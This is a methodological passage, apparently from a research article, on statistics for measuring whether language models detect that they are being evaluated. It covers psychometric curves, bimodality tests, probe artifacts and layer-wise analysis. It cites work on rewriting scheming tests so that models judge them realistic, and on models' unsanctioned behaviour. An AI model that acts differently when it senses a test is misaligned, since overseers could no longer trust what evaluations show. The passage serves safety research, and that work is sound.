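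### The psychometric function

With a scale in hand, the experimenter fits a curve to the responses. The usual choice, borrowed from the study of perception, is the psychometric function. For yes-or-no responses it gives the probability of a "yes" at cue strength x:

P(x) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

It has four parameters:

- α is the crossing point, the cue strength at which the curve is halfway between its limits. P equals 0.5 there only if the limits are equally far from 0 and 1.
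- β is the slope. The curve covers the middle 80% of its rise over a distance of about 4.4/β.
- L is the lower limit, the rate of "yes" responses when there is no evidence of a test.
- U is the upper limit, the rate when the evidence is overwhelming. Perception researchers usually write it as 1 − λ, where λ is the lapse rate, as in *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight.

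For a probe score the same formula works with L and U in score units, and the experimenter fits it by least squares. For yes-or-no data the standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. If kᵢ of nᵢ runs at level xᵢ gave a "yes", the fit maximises

Σᵢ [kᵢ ln P(xᵢ) + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − P(xᵢ))]

The curve's upper and lower limits need the most care. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they persist however strong the stimulus is, because too narrow a range of stimuli can also produce errors on the easiest items. A series of test cues that stops at a moderately strong one has the same weakness, since its upper limit is an extrapolation. A limit can also be measured directly. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* set the lower limit to the response rate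 on trials with no stimulus, and an experimenter could use prompts with no test cues in the same way. The crossing point and slope are generally easier to estimate. *ALINE* (2025), a method that chooses the next stimulus adaptively, concentrated its trials near the crossing point when it targeted those two parameters.

More than one process can produce an S-shaped curve, so the process cannot be inferred from the shape alone. The standard explanation is that the observer compares a noisy internal signal with a criterion. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives the same shape from a decision-maker who must spend effort to tell similar cases apart.

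### A worked example with seven cue levels

Suppose an experimenter writes 200 agent scenarios, each in seven versions that range from level 0, with no test cue, to level 6, with an explicit statement that the task is a benchmark. The model works through each version once, and the experimenter then asks it whether it was in a test.

| Cue strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
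| "Test" answers out of 200 | 12 | 18 | 41 | 95 | 149 | 172 | 178 |
| Share | 6% | 9% | 20.5% | 47.5% | 74.5% | 86% | 89% |

By eye, the shares level off near 6% and 89%, and the model reaches the midpoint, 47.5%, at level 3. Maximum likelihood gives the following estimates, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Parameter | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing point α | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
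| Slope β | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Lower limit L | 5% | 1% to 9% |
| Upper limit U | 90% | 86% to 94% |

If the experimenter repeated the study many times, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value, assuming the formula is right and the runs are independent. The crossing point is well determined, but the slope is less certain, and the middle 80% of the rise could take anywhere from 2.3 to 4.0 levels. With 20 scenarios instead of 200, the intervals would be about three times as wide. Slopes from roughly 0.3 to 2.7 would then fit the data, so the study could not distinguish a gentle rise from a fairly abrupt one.

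The runs here are not fully independent, because the same scenario appears at all seven levels. Bootstrapping over scenarios gives a better interval. This involves drawing 200 scenarios at random with replacement, refitting the curve, and repeating both steps about a thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

The slope also depends on choices unrelated to the language model being tested. Fixing the curve's limits at 0% and 100% would reduce the slope from 1.5 to about 0.9, because the responses level off short of those limits and a shallower curve would fit them better. Changing the spacing between cue levels would also change the slope. When cue levels are ranked but the distances between them are not measured, slopes are comparable only between models tested on the same set of levels.

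### FLIPACT, an evidence scale computed by rule

The most careful example of this method comes from research on when a model should act. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions that each describe a physical situation and a tool and ask whether using the tool is a wise choice. The situation has a state v, where 0 is normal and "slightly", "very" and "dangerously" stand for distances of 1, 2 and 3. The tool moves the state by μ steps in direction δ. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings the situation:

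ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture to a very dry room (v = −2) gets a score, ΔU, of 2 − 0 = +2. A dehumidifier that removes three steps from the same room scores 2 − 5 = −3. The right answer is "yes" whenever ΔU is above zero. Language models annotated what each tool does, but the rule computed every score and answer, so the scale has a fixed zero and is the same for every model. Each set of questions pairs the same tools with opposite states, so a model cannot answer correctly from a humidifier's purpose alone.

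Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models and fitted each one's rate of "yes" answers with a logistic curve that has a slope and a crossing point but no free limits. They examined the shape more closely in the 21 models whose crossing points they could determine well with reasoning turned off. The median rates in those models were:

| Evidence score ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
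| Median rate of "yes" | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The models responded to the sign of the evidence but not its size. The rate of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0, significantly in 19 of the 21 models, and was roughly flat on either side. No model answered "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. On held-out questions, a step function with one rate per side predicted about as well as the logistic curve, which did reliably better in only 3 of the 21 models. The comparison somewhat favours the step, because the researchers chose its location using the same curves and the logistic had to run from 0 to 1. The flatness might also partly reflect the questions, which convey a tool's strength only through its name. When another model repeated the annotation, it assigned exactly the same strength to only two tools in three.

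The missing limits also affect what the fitted crossing point means. In 9 of the 21 models, the rate of "yes" never reaches one half, so their reported crossing points come only from the fitted curve. The rate halfway between the two plateaus in the table would be about 0.3, which the data reach between cue strengths of −1 and 0. The published crossing points are mostly positive because the upper plateau is low, so Dong and colleagues use only their sign and rank.

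They also reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, to separate reluctance to act from a habit of answering "no". Of the 16 models tested this way, four answered "no" to most questions under both wordings, so their apparent caution was mainly a preference for answering "no". Studies that measure evaluation awareness with yes-or-no answers need the same control, asking both "is this a test?" and "is this real use?".

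Test cues have no comparable rule, because no physical law determines how much evidence a placeholder file name provides. Researchers can still apply the rest of the method by defining the scale before looking at any model's responses, using several levels of cue strength, comparing how well a smooth curve and a step fit held-out items, and checking whether the answers depend on the wording.

### Averaging can turn steps into a slope

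The gradual rise in "test" answers in the worked example could come from 200 scenarios in which the model's answer either never changes or switches in a single step. Suppose the model answers "test" at every level in 12 scenarios and at no level in 22. In the rest, it switches to "test" once and doesn't switch back: 6 scenarios switch between levels 0 and 1, 23 between 1 and 2, 54 between 2 and 3, 54 between 3 and 4, 23 between 4 and 5, and 6 between 5 and 6. Together, these scenarios produce exactly the counts in the table, and therefore the same fitted slope of 1.5.

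This happens because scenarios differ in how suspicious they look before the experimenter adds any cue. If each scenario has slope β and the crossing points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the slope of the pooled curve is approximately

β_pooled ≈ β / √(1 + πβ²σ²/8)

With β = 6 and σ = 1, the pooled slope is about 1.5, a quarter of the slope in any one scenario. Making the individual curves steeper barely changes this, because the pooled slope cannot exceed about 1.6/σ. A shallow pooled curve may therefore mostly reflect how much the scenarios differ. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* describes a related distortion that can occur within one subject when earlier trials influence later ones.

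FLIPACT may show the same effect. Each model answered each question once, but Dong and colleagues ran nine models a second time and got the same answer on 93% to 100% of questions. A "yes" rate near one half therefore seems to reflect mostly a mix of questions that reliably get a "yes" and questions that reliably get a "no".

The remedy is to keep the results for each scenario separate. Even with one run per level, about 10% of the 200 scenarios (0.745 × 0.14) would get "test" at level 4 and "not a test" at level 5 if they all shared the gradual curve, whereas none would if each had a step. Repeated runs show the difference more directly. In 20 runs at level 3, a scenario on the shared curve would get about 9 or 10 "test" answers, while a scenario with a step would get 0 or 20.

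The model to fit then gives every scenario i its own crossing point:

Pᵢ(x) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−β(x − αᵢ)))

Sharing the slope and limits across scenarios reduces the number of parameters, and treating the αᵢ as draws from a common distribution makes the estimates more stable for scenarios with few runs. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used a similar structure to study unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models and 11 environments. Their logistic regression gives each combination of model and environment its own intercept, which shifts the curve sideways, but keeps the effects of the factors they varied the same across combinations. With enough runs, an experimenter can also let the slope and limits vary between scenarios and check whether that improves predictions on held-out runs.

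Fitting a separate slope for each scenario removes the distortion from averaging, but the slope still cannot show whether the internal state is graded. As with the invented models A and B, a graded state can produce a steep curve, and a two-state one can produce a gradual curve. Distinguishing the two kinds of state requires the individual probe scores at a fixed cue strength.

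## Testing whether scores form one continuum or two states

Researchers rewrote some of Apollo Research's scheming tests to look more like real use, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate the probability that each scenario was an evaluation. Its estimates fell only from 0.90–0.98 for the original scenarios to 0.80–0.90 after two rounds of rewriting, while real prompts mostly got 0.10–0.35. Someone who had built similar environments for a UK AISI bounty programme suggested that this small drop might represent more progress than it appeared to. In that person's experience, recent Claude models gave unrealistic environments a probability of 0.7–0.9 and realistic ones 0.1–0.3, so a scenario might have to come close to a tipping point before the probability fell much. The person was recalling only a couple of environments and offered this as one data point.

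Even if the recollection is accurate, a graded state could explain it, because it compares different environments. Suppose the stated probability follows one smooth curve in cue strength x:

p(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + e^(−3(x − 3)))

If scores rise along a single continuous curve that is steep around cue strength 3, environments at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 5 could score 0.20, 0.23, 0.77 and 0.80. These scores form two clusters only because the curve is steep around 3 and nobody built an environment there. To test for two states, an experimenter has to hold the cue strength near 3 and look at individual scores. Most would lie around 0.5 if there were one continuum, whereas about half would lie near 0.2 and half near 0.8 if there were two states.

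Stated probabilities and ratings are poorly suited to this test because the scale itself can create groups, as it did for the judge in Kissane and colleagues' study. Heidari and colleagues had a judge rate 3,000 outputs from each of six models for verbalised awareness, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs got a 0. In five of the models, a few outputs got a 3 and none got a 2. A 2 meant explicit awareness and a 3 meant strategic adaptation, so the scores mark different kinds of remark, and the absence of 2s is not a gap in the middle of one quantity. Probe scores taken before the logistic function are better suited because they have no fixed ends and no bias towards round numbers.

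### A frozen model has no noise of its own

A person's brain response varies slightly each time they hear the same faint sound. But a language model with fixed weights has activations that depend only on its input, so a probe that reads the prompt gives the same score on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. As van Rooyen (2026) points out in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, the variation therefore has to come from the stimuli.

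An experimenter can introduce variation between trials by writing many prompts with the same test cue and varying details that should not matter, such as names, file contents and the order of paragraphs. In a brain, two states at one stimulus strength can arise from internal fluctuations, but in a frozen model they would mean that irrelevant details put the model in one state on some prompts and in the other state on the rest. They could also mean that the details were relevant after all, and that prompts with the same nominal cue strength differ in how strongly they suggest a test.

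Probe scores taken after the model has begun to write vary between runs of the same prompt, because models usually pick their words partly at random and each run's text becomes input for everything that follows. But only some runs will contain a remark about being tested, so scores taken after that point may split into two groups simply because of this difference in the text.

### Three tests of a distribution's shape

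Given a few hundred scores at one cue strength, most analysts would start with a histogram and then run Hartigan's dip test. The dip test uses the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of scores at or below x. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve G with that shape:

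Dip = min_G max_x |F(x) − G(x)|

Two equal clusters far apart give a dip of 0.25, the largest possible value. To get a p-value, the analyst draws many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, the single-peaked shape most easily mistaken for two peaks, and calculates the fraction whose dip is at least as large as that of the observed scores. For 200 scores, the 5% cutoff is 0.037, according to *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions*.

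Using a uniform distribution as the reference makes the dip test cautious. The gene study applied it to 22,283 genes. About 1,100 would have passed the cutoff by chance if every gene had a uniform distribution, but only 8 did. By comparison, 1,596 genes passed the recommended cutoff for a rival score, the bimodality index. The cutoff for the dip also falls as the sample grows, so an analyst cannot compare raw dips from cue levels with different numbers of scores. To put dips on one scale, Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, subtract the mean dip of uniform samples of the same size and divide by the standard deviation of those samples' dips. They also warn that trivial irregularities can become statistically significant in very large samples.

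The bimodality coefficient is easier to compute. It needs only the sample size n, the skewness m₃ (how lopsided the scores are) and the excess kurtosis m₄ (how heavy their tails are compared with a normal distribution):

BC = (m₃² + 1) / (m₄ + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

In a large sample, the second term in the denominator is close to 3. A uniform distribution then has a bimodality coefficient of 1/(3 − 1.2) = 5/9, or about 0.56, and analysts conventionally read anything higher as a sign of two peaks. But the coefficient rises with squared skewness, so a skewed distribution with one peak can also score high. An exponential distribution, which has a single peak and a long tail, has skewness m₃ = 2 and excess kurtosis m₄ = 6, which also gives exactly 5/9. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) constructed a skewed sample with one peak that got a higher coefficient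 than a similar sample with two. They add that the coefficient has no known distribution under the hypothesis of one peak, so it cannot give a p-value. The coefficient is a bad choice here because probe scores that bunch up against an upper plateau will often be skewed.

The remaining method fits one normal distribution and then a mixture of two, and compares them by the Bayesian information criterion:

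BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood of the scores under the fitted distribution and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. One normal has two parameters, and a mixture of two has five (two means, two spreads and the share of scores in one component). With 200 scores, the mixture has to raise ln L by about 8 to match the single normal's BIC. The mixture can have the lower BIC even when there is only one state, because one normal fits a single skewed hump badly and two overlapping normals fit it fairly well.

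### Two real states can make one peak

All three methods examine the shape of the scores, and two states need not leave a visible mark on it. The limit depends on d-prime, the distance between two groups of scores in units of their spread. Take two normal distributions with equal spread and equal shares. By symmetry, the halfway point between their means is either a valley or a peak of the combined distribution, depending on the sign of the second derivative there. A normal curve bends upwards only at points more than one standard deviation from its mean, and the halfway point is d′/2 standard deviations from both means. The second derivative is therefore proportional to

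d′²/4 − 1

The combined distribution has two peaks only if d′ is greater than 2, a result that goes back to 1904. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives the argument and applies it to a textbook example of two peaks, the heights of men and women. In American survey data the two means were 5.2 inches apart, but two peaks would have required about 6.1 inches. The combined distribution therefore has one peak, even though the two groups are real.

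For normal distributions with equal spread, d-prime converts to AUROC by

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A d-prime of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. The probe that Nguyen and colleagues carried forward had an AUROC of 0.816, or a d-prime of about 1.3. If every test put the model in a high state and every ordinary request put it in a low one, this probe's scores would still form a single hump.

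Detecting two states in practice requires more separation than the theoretical minimum. In simulations from *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* (Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch, 2020), the dip test was reliably significant only at separations of about 2.4 or more, even with 31,000 points. The table also includes conditions from Schilling and colleagues and the separation at which the bimodality coefficient of an equal mixture exceeds 5/9, which follows from the mixture's kurtosis.

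| Sign of two states | d-prime needed | Matching AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two peaks exist, equal shares | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| Dip test significant with 31,000 scores, equal shares | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Two peaks exist, 30% of scores in one state | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| Valley about 36% lower than the peaks, equal shares | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| Bimodality coefficient above 5/9, equal shares | 3.7 | 0.996 |

A BIC comparison can favor two states even when the scores have a single peak, but this takes a great many scores if the separation is low. At a d-prime of 1.3, an equal mixture of two normals improves the log-likelihood by only about 0.0008 per score over the best single normal. Offsetting the penalty for three extra parameters would take well over 10,000 scores at one cue strength. Even then, the result would depend on the scores in each state being almost exactly normal, since slight skew could produce an equal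 gain.

The AUROC alone cannot show whether the scores form one continuum or two states, because the states may not match the labels "test" and "ordinary request". If 82% of tests and 18% of ordinary requests put the model in the high state, and the scores of the two states did not overlap, the AUROC would also be 0.82, but the histogram would show two obvious groups. The histogram is therefore always worth plotting, although a single hump from a probe of this quality is not evidence for a graded state.

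### The spread of scores across cue levels

There is more information in how the distribution changes as the cues get stronger. In a graded state, the whole distribution moves. In a two-state one, runs transfer from a low group to a high group, so the scores are most varied when the groups are about equal in size. If a share A of runs is in the high state, the states are a distance D apart and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

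variance = σ² + A(1 − A)D²

The invented model B has a state that is always 0 or 1, so adding probe noise with a standard deviation of 0.77 gives a d-prime of 1.3. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.77 at cue strengths 0 and 4, and 0.92 at cue strength 2, where half the runs are in each state. With about 300 scores at each of two cue strengths, this difference would be roughly three standard errors. Detecting the same states from the shape of the score distribution at one cue strength would take 10,000 or more scores.

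*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to study whether people become conscious of a sound gradually or all at once. Twenty participants listened to vowels in noise, at levels from inaudible to clear, while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity (EEG). For each moment after the sound, the researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish trials with no sound from trials with a loud one, then scored trials at the levels in between by their distance from its boundary. An evaluation-awareness probe trained on clear tests and clear ordinary requests works the same way.

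For about the first 200 milliseconds, the spread of scores was flat or rose slightly with loudness. From about 250 milliseconds, it was greatest at intermediate loudness, as the formula predicts for two states. Sergent and colleagues then compared three models of the single-trial scores. In the null model, loudness had no effect. In the graded model, one distribution moved smoothly with loudness, and in the two-state model, trials switched from a low to a high distribution. They fitted each model to some of the trials and computed the probability of the remaining trials under that model. The graded model did best at first, and the two-state model did best for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds.

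The evidence is weaker than that summary suggests. When van Rooyen reanalysed the released data, the same broad sequence appeared, but the two-state model's advantage in the clearest stretch was small and held for only 12 to 14 of the 20 participants. Differences in response timing would also increase the spread at any fixed moment, and a two-state model can fit this extra spread better than the published graded one. When van Rooyen let both kinds of model vary in the timing and size of the response, the 95% interval for the two-state advantage included zero. The same timing problem affects a probe that reads a long agent transcript at a fixed step, because the language model may pick up the cues earlier in some runs than in others. It does not affect a probe that reads a single prompt.

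### What happened when the test moved to a language model

Van Rooyen's main question was how often a test of this kind would give the wrong answer if applied to a language model. Nobody knows whether a real model's scores come from a graded or a two-state process, so the audit used scores simulated from a known process of one type or the other. Each simulated dataset has 10,752 scores, one for each of 168 texts for each of 64 concepts. Cue strength is the number of clues about the concept in a text, from 0 to 8.

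The audit compares two families of models. In the basic graded model, the score y at cue strength k follows one normal distribution whose mean rises along a logistic curve and whose spread may change with the mean:

y ~ N(μ(k), σ(k)²)

The basic two-state model is a mixture, in which the share A(k) in the high state rises along a logistic curve and the high state itself may also move:

y ~ (1 − A(k)) N(μ_L, σ²) + A(k) N(μ_H(k), σ²)

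Each family has a base model and three variants. In both families, one variant lets the crossing point differ between concepts. The remaining graded variants either let the spread differ between concepts or allow skew. The remaining two-state variants either give the two states different spreads or allow some high-state scores when there are no clues.

To compare the families, the procedure sets aside a fifth of the concepts, chooses the best member of each family using the rest, and computes the probability that each chosen member assigns to the scores set aside. The statistic for a held-out concept c with n scores is

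Δ_c = (ln q_two-state − ln q_graded) / n

where q is the joint probability density of all the concept's scores. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A Δ of 0.01 means that the two-state model made that concept's 168 scores e^1.68, or about 5.4, times as probable. A flexible model gets no automatic advantage, because it has not seen the scores it has to predict. If the 95% interval for the average Δ lies above zero the verdict is two-state, if it lies below zero the verdict is graded, and otherwise the result is inconclusive.

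The audit ran this procedure on 600 two-state datasets and 12,000 graded ones from twelve settings. It also ran a simpler version that used only the two basic models from the EEG study, and tried the dip test and BIC on the same kinds of data.

| Method | Graded datasets called two-state, of 12,000 | Two-state datasets found, of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Two inherited models only | 989 | – |
| Dip test | 0 | 18 |
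| One or two normals by BIC | 5,577 | 412 |
| Audited procedure | 0 | 599 |

Almost all of the inherited models' errors came from two settings. The setting where crossing points varied most between concepts produced 651 errors in 1,000 datasets, and the one where spread varied most produced 337. There were no errors when concepts did not differ. The errors arise because concepts with graded responses but different crossing points split into two groups at any one cue strength, some already near the top of their curves and others still near the bottom. A graded model with a single crossing point cannot represent that split, so the mixture fits better. This is the reverse of the averaging problem with response curves, where steps blended into a slope. Agent scenarios that differ in how suspicious they look before anyone adds a cue would split in the same way. These counts don't show that the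 EEG study was wrong, since van Rooyen carried over only the forms of its models, not its fitting or decision rule.

The dip test's results follow from the d-prime limit. In van Rooyen's parallel simulations of the EEG data, the two states were 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the test detected none of the 50 two-state datasets. BIC mostly made the opposite error. It chose two components for 90 of 100 simulated graded EEG datasets that had no variation in timing or size, because pooling people with different noise levels gives a distribution that isn't normal. Those errors disappeared when each person's scores were scaled by their own noise level.

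The audited procedure did far better, but the test datasets favoured it. Every graded dataset came from a model in the procedure's own graded family, and none came close to the boundary between verdicts. Only the graded family could represent differences in spread between concepts, which also pushed the verdicts towards graded. The two-state datasets were easy to detect. Even the weakest effect, 0.003 nats per score, adds up to about 32 nats over 10,752 scores, and detection was almost perfect at that level, so the audit doesn't show where detection begins to fail. The counts show that modelling differences between items matters a great deal, but they don't give an error rate for kinds of graded data that the audit didn't include.

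The procedure also produces 95% intervals that are too narrow. At six of the twelve graded settings, the interval contained the average result of repeated simulations in fewer than 90% of datasets. At the worst setting it did so in only 21.6%, though a few extreme datasets made the average itself unstable there. The procedure resamples concepts but keeps their scores fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from refitting the models. This caused no wrong verdicts because every interval was well below zero, but it would cause them for results close to zero. Van Rooyen therefore does not consider the procedure ready for a confirmatory study and is working on a replacement.

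The audit provides almost no evidence about real language models. One trial run used activations from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with sixteen concepts at one layer, and returned "graded". Van Rooyen doesn't treat this result as evidence, because the stimuli were a development version and the detection rate came from datasets with 64 concepts. The concepts were also things like animals and foods, so even a firm result would not have been about evaluation awareness.

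### How the probe can create or hide two clusters

Van Rooyen simulated scores rather than activations, so the simulation leaves out a further source of error. Researchers train a probe on clear tests and clear ordinary requests, then apply it to ambiguous prompts. Training picks the direction that best separates the two extremes, which can exaggerate the separation.

The effect is largest on the training prompts. Suppose there are two sets of 200 prompts, and the 4,000 numbers in each prompt's activations are independent noise from the same distribution. The averages of the two sets will still differ by about √(2 × 4,000/200) = 6.3 standard deviations by chance. Along the direction between those averages, the training prompts form two clusters 6.3 standard deviations apart, while fresh prompts form a single group. Real activations are correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but a histogram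 of training scores is still not evidence of two states.

Fresh prompts remove this problem, but a probe may still respond mainly to layout, as Devbunova's standard probe did. Such a probe will split ambiguous prompts into two groups, for example those with and without lettered answer options, even if the model's evaluation awareness increases gradually.

A probe that is poorly aligned with the axis separating two states can also make them look like one. If the noise is equal in all directions, states that are 3 standard deviations apart along that axis are only 1.8 apart on a probe whose cosine with it is 0.6. A histogram would have two clear peaks along the axis but only one along the probe. Noël's probes pointed in quite different directions depending on their wording, so researchers can't assume that their own probe is well aligned.

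### A procedure for evaluation-awareness scores

No published test has yet put evaluation-awareness scores through all of these checks. The following procedure combines them.

1. Write several dozen scenarios, each at five or more cue levels, with extra levels near the crossing point of the response curve. At each level, write several variants that differ only in details that shouldn't matter. For a handful of scenarios, write about 200 variants at the crossing point, so that the distribution within one scenario is visible.
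2. Score every prompt with a probe trained on other prompts, before the logistic function and before the model starts to write. Do not sort runs by whether the model later says it is in a test, because cutting a graded quantity in two can make the averages look like a step.
3. Plot each scenario separately and run the dip test within the large ones. A significant dip is good evidence of two clusters in those scores, though the variants may differ in some unnoticed way that explains them. A non-significant dip means little unless the states would be at least 2.4 standard deviations apart.
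4. Check whether the spread within scenarios peaks at intermediate cue levels. The peak has to appear within scenarios, because differences between them produce one in the pooled scores.
5. Fit a graded and a two-state family to all levels together. Give both the same freedom to vary between scenarios, in crossing point and in spread, and allow skew in both. Compare them on scenarios left out of the fitting, and compute the interval by resampling whole scenarios and refitting each time.
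6. Before looking at the real comparison, run the whole analysis on simulated scores with the same numbers of scenarios and variants. Include two-state data with a d-prime as low as the real probe's, graded data with widely varying crossing points, and some graded data that neither family can represent exactly. Report both error rates.
7. Test the projection as well. Take activations from ordinary prompts, add a shift whose size rises smoothly with cue strength, train a new probe on the extremes and repeat the analysis. A two-state verdict on these activations comes from the method. Then repeat the real analysis with probes built from other wordings.

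The conclusion should be "two-state", "graded" or "undetermined", and "undetermined" is quite likely with a probe whose AUROC is around 0.82. The scores should be called "graded" only if graded models predict the held-out scenarios better than two-state models do, and simulations show that the same design would have detected two states at the separation in question.

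## Locating where in the network a gradual signal becomes a step

The tests in the previous section use scores from one layer, and their results may hold only for that layer. Each layer adds a nonlinear function of its input to the residual stream, so a quantity that rises steadily with cue strength in early layers may jump abruptly in later ones.

Suppose a model's internal estimate that it is in a test starts as a number x between 0 and 1, and each of five stages replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and pushes every other value slightly away from 0.5. A prompt that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and then 0.97, while one that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.03. An early probe would give both prompts middling scores, but a late probe would score the first as almost certainly a test and the second as almost certainly an ordinary request.

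The distribution also changes shape. If irrelevant details spread the early scores evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the late scores cluster towards 0.03 and 0.97, with few in between. It would then be right to call the early layer "graded" and reasonable to call the late layer "two-state". The early values may also remain in the residual stream, so a late layer could hold the step along one direction and the graded value along another. A probe trained on clear cases might detect either.

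The accuracy of existing probes for evaluation awareness varies with depth. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Heidari and colleagues tested, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and was near chance after that. When they averaged over all tokens, probes in the middle layers also separated tests from ordinary use, so the information was still in the network. Across the 35 models that Nayan and colleagues studied, the best layer for probing was at a median of 0.46 of the network's depth, and Manek found that the best layer shifts with model size.

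*The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes fitting a logistic curve to probe accuracy across layers, and *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's ranking of multiple-choice options settles at layer 25. Both papers describe how suddenly something changes across layers, which doesn't show whether the scores at any one layer are graded. For example, a probe could become accurate abruptly at layer 20 and still give scores there that rise smoothly with cue strength.

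### Categorical perception and its three signs

Psychologists have studied a similar change in people, called categorical perception. Goldstone and Hendrickson (2009) explain in *Categorical perception* that people distinguish two stimuli from different categories more easily than two equally different stimuli from the same category. In the classic experiment, Liberman and colleagues synthesised syllables in equal steps from "be" through "de" to "ge". Listeners' labels changed abruptly at two points along the series, and their ability to tell nearby sounds apart peaked at about the same points.

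Categorical perception has three signs: a steep labelling curve, a peak in discrimination, and stretched internal distances at the boundary. The third is hard to check in a person but easy to check in a language model. The labelling curve alone is weak evidence. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* points out that a shallow curve can come from a listener who hears fine gradations or from one who answers inconsistently.

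If listeners kept only the label, their labels would predict how well they discriminate. For two sounds that they put in the same category with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of a correct answer in a forced choice would be

P(correct) = (1 + (p₁ − p₂)²) / 2

For two sounds labelled "be" 95% and 85% of the time, the formula predicts that listeners will tell them apart with an accuracy of 0.505, which is close to guessing. For sounds labelled "be" 80% and 20% of the time, it predicts 0.68. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that listeners usually do better than the formula predicts, so they must retain some graded detail along with the label. The predictions are more accurate when listeners have to remember the sounds for longer.

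Artificial networks can acquire the same stretching through training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, showed that networks trained to classify expand the space around category boundaries and compress it elsewhere, more strongly in deeper layers. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) describes this with Fisher information, a measure of how detectable a small change in the input is. With two categories, where p(x) is the probability of one of them, the information about category is

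F(x) = p′(x)² / (p(x)(1 − p(x)))

Optimal learning makes the network's sensitivity follow F. If p is a logistic curve with slope β, then F = β²p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Detectability is proportional to the square root of F, so a small change at the boundary is about 2.3 times as detectable as the same change where p = 0.95. These networks learned from labelled categories, whereas a language model learns mostly by predicting text. The theory therefore predicts greater sensitivity at the boundary between tests and ordinary use only if that distinction affects what the model writes.

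### The digit-count study

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for these signs in six open models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. The models read the numbers 4 to 20 in ordinary sentences. At each layer, Cacioli averaged the activations for each number over four sentences, measured the distance between every pair of numbers, and compared two predictions of those distances:

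graded: |log xᵢ − log xⱼ|

graded with a step: |log xᵢ − log xⱼ| + 1 if the two numbers have different digit counts

In all six models, the prediction with a step correlated better with the measured distances at every middle layer that Cacioli had chosen for the main analysis. The table shows how much the step improved the correlation, averaged over those layers, with the range across models.

| Boundary tested | Change in correlation |
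|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| 99 to 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| At 15, where the digit count stays the same | below 0 |
| At 150, where the digit count stays the same | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| Cold to hot, at about 22°C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Midway through invented words with a stated order | +0.004 to +0.017 |

The improvements at 10 and 100 aren't directly comparable, because a fixed step of 1 is large relative to the logarithmic distances between 70 and 130, the range used for the second boundary.

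The other two signs were mostly missing. When Cacioli asked the models to label the numbers by digit count, Gemma switched sharply at 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12, but the rest showed no boundary. The study could not test discrimination, because four models answered "which is larger?" correctly at least 99.9% of the time and the other two performed at chance. All six models showed stretched distances, but none showed the full pattern.

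Cacioli attributes the stretching to input format because it appears where the written form changes but not between cold and hot. That control is suggestive, but "hot" has a fuzzy boundary. The range of −20 to 100°C also includes changes in written form that could hide a modest effect at 22°C. The Llama models make it harder still to separate format from learning. Their tokeniser turns both "9" and "10" into single tokens, so the input does not directly show that 10 has more digits. Llama must have learned the difference from how numbers occur in text, even though it couldn't report the boundary when prompted. The untuned Llama model also had the stretching, so instruction training did not create it.

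The step was absent from both the early and late layers. This fits poorly with Cacioli's suggestion that the embeddings already contain the discontinuity and later layers amplify it. It also means that a step found in the middle of a network may be gone by the end.

### Blending two tokens

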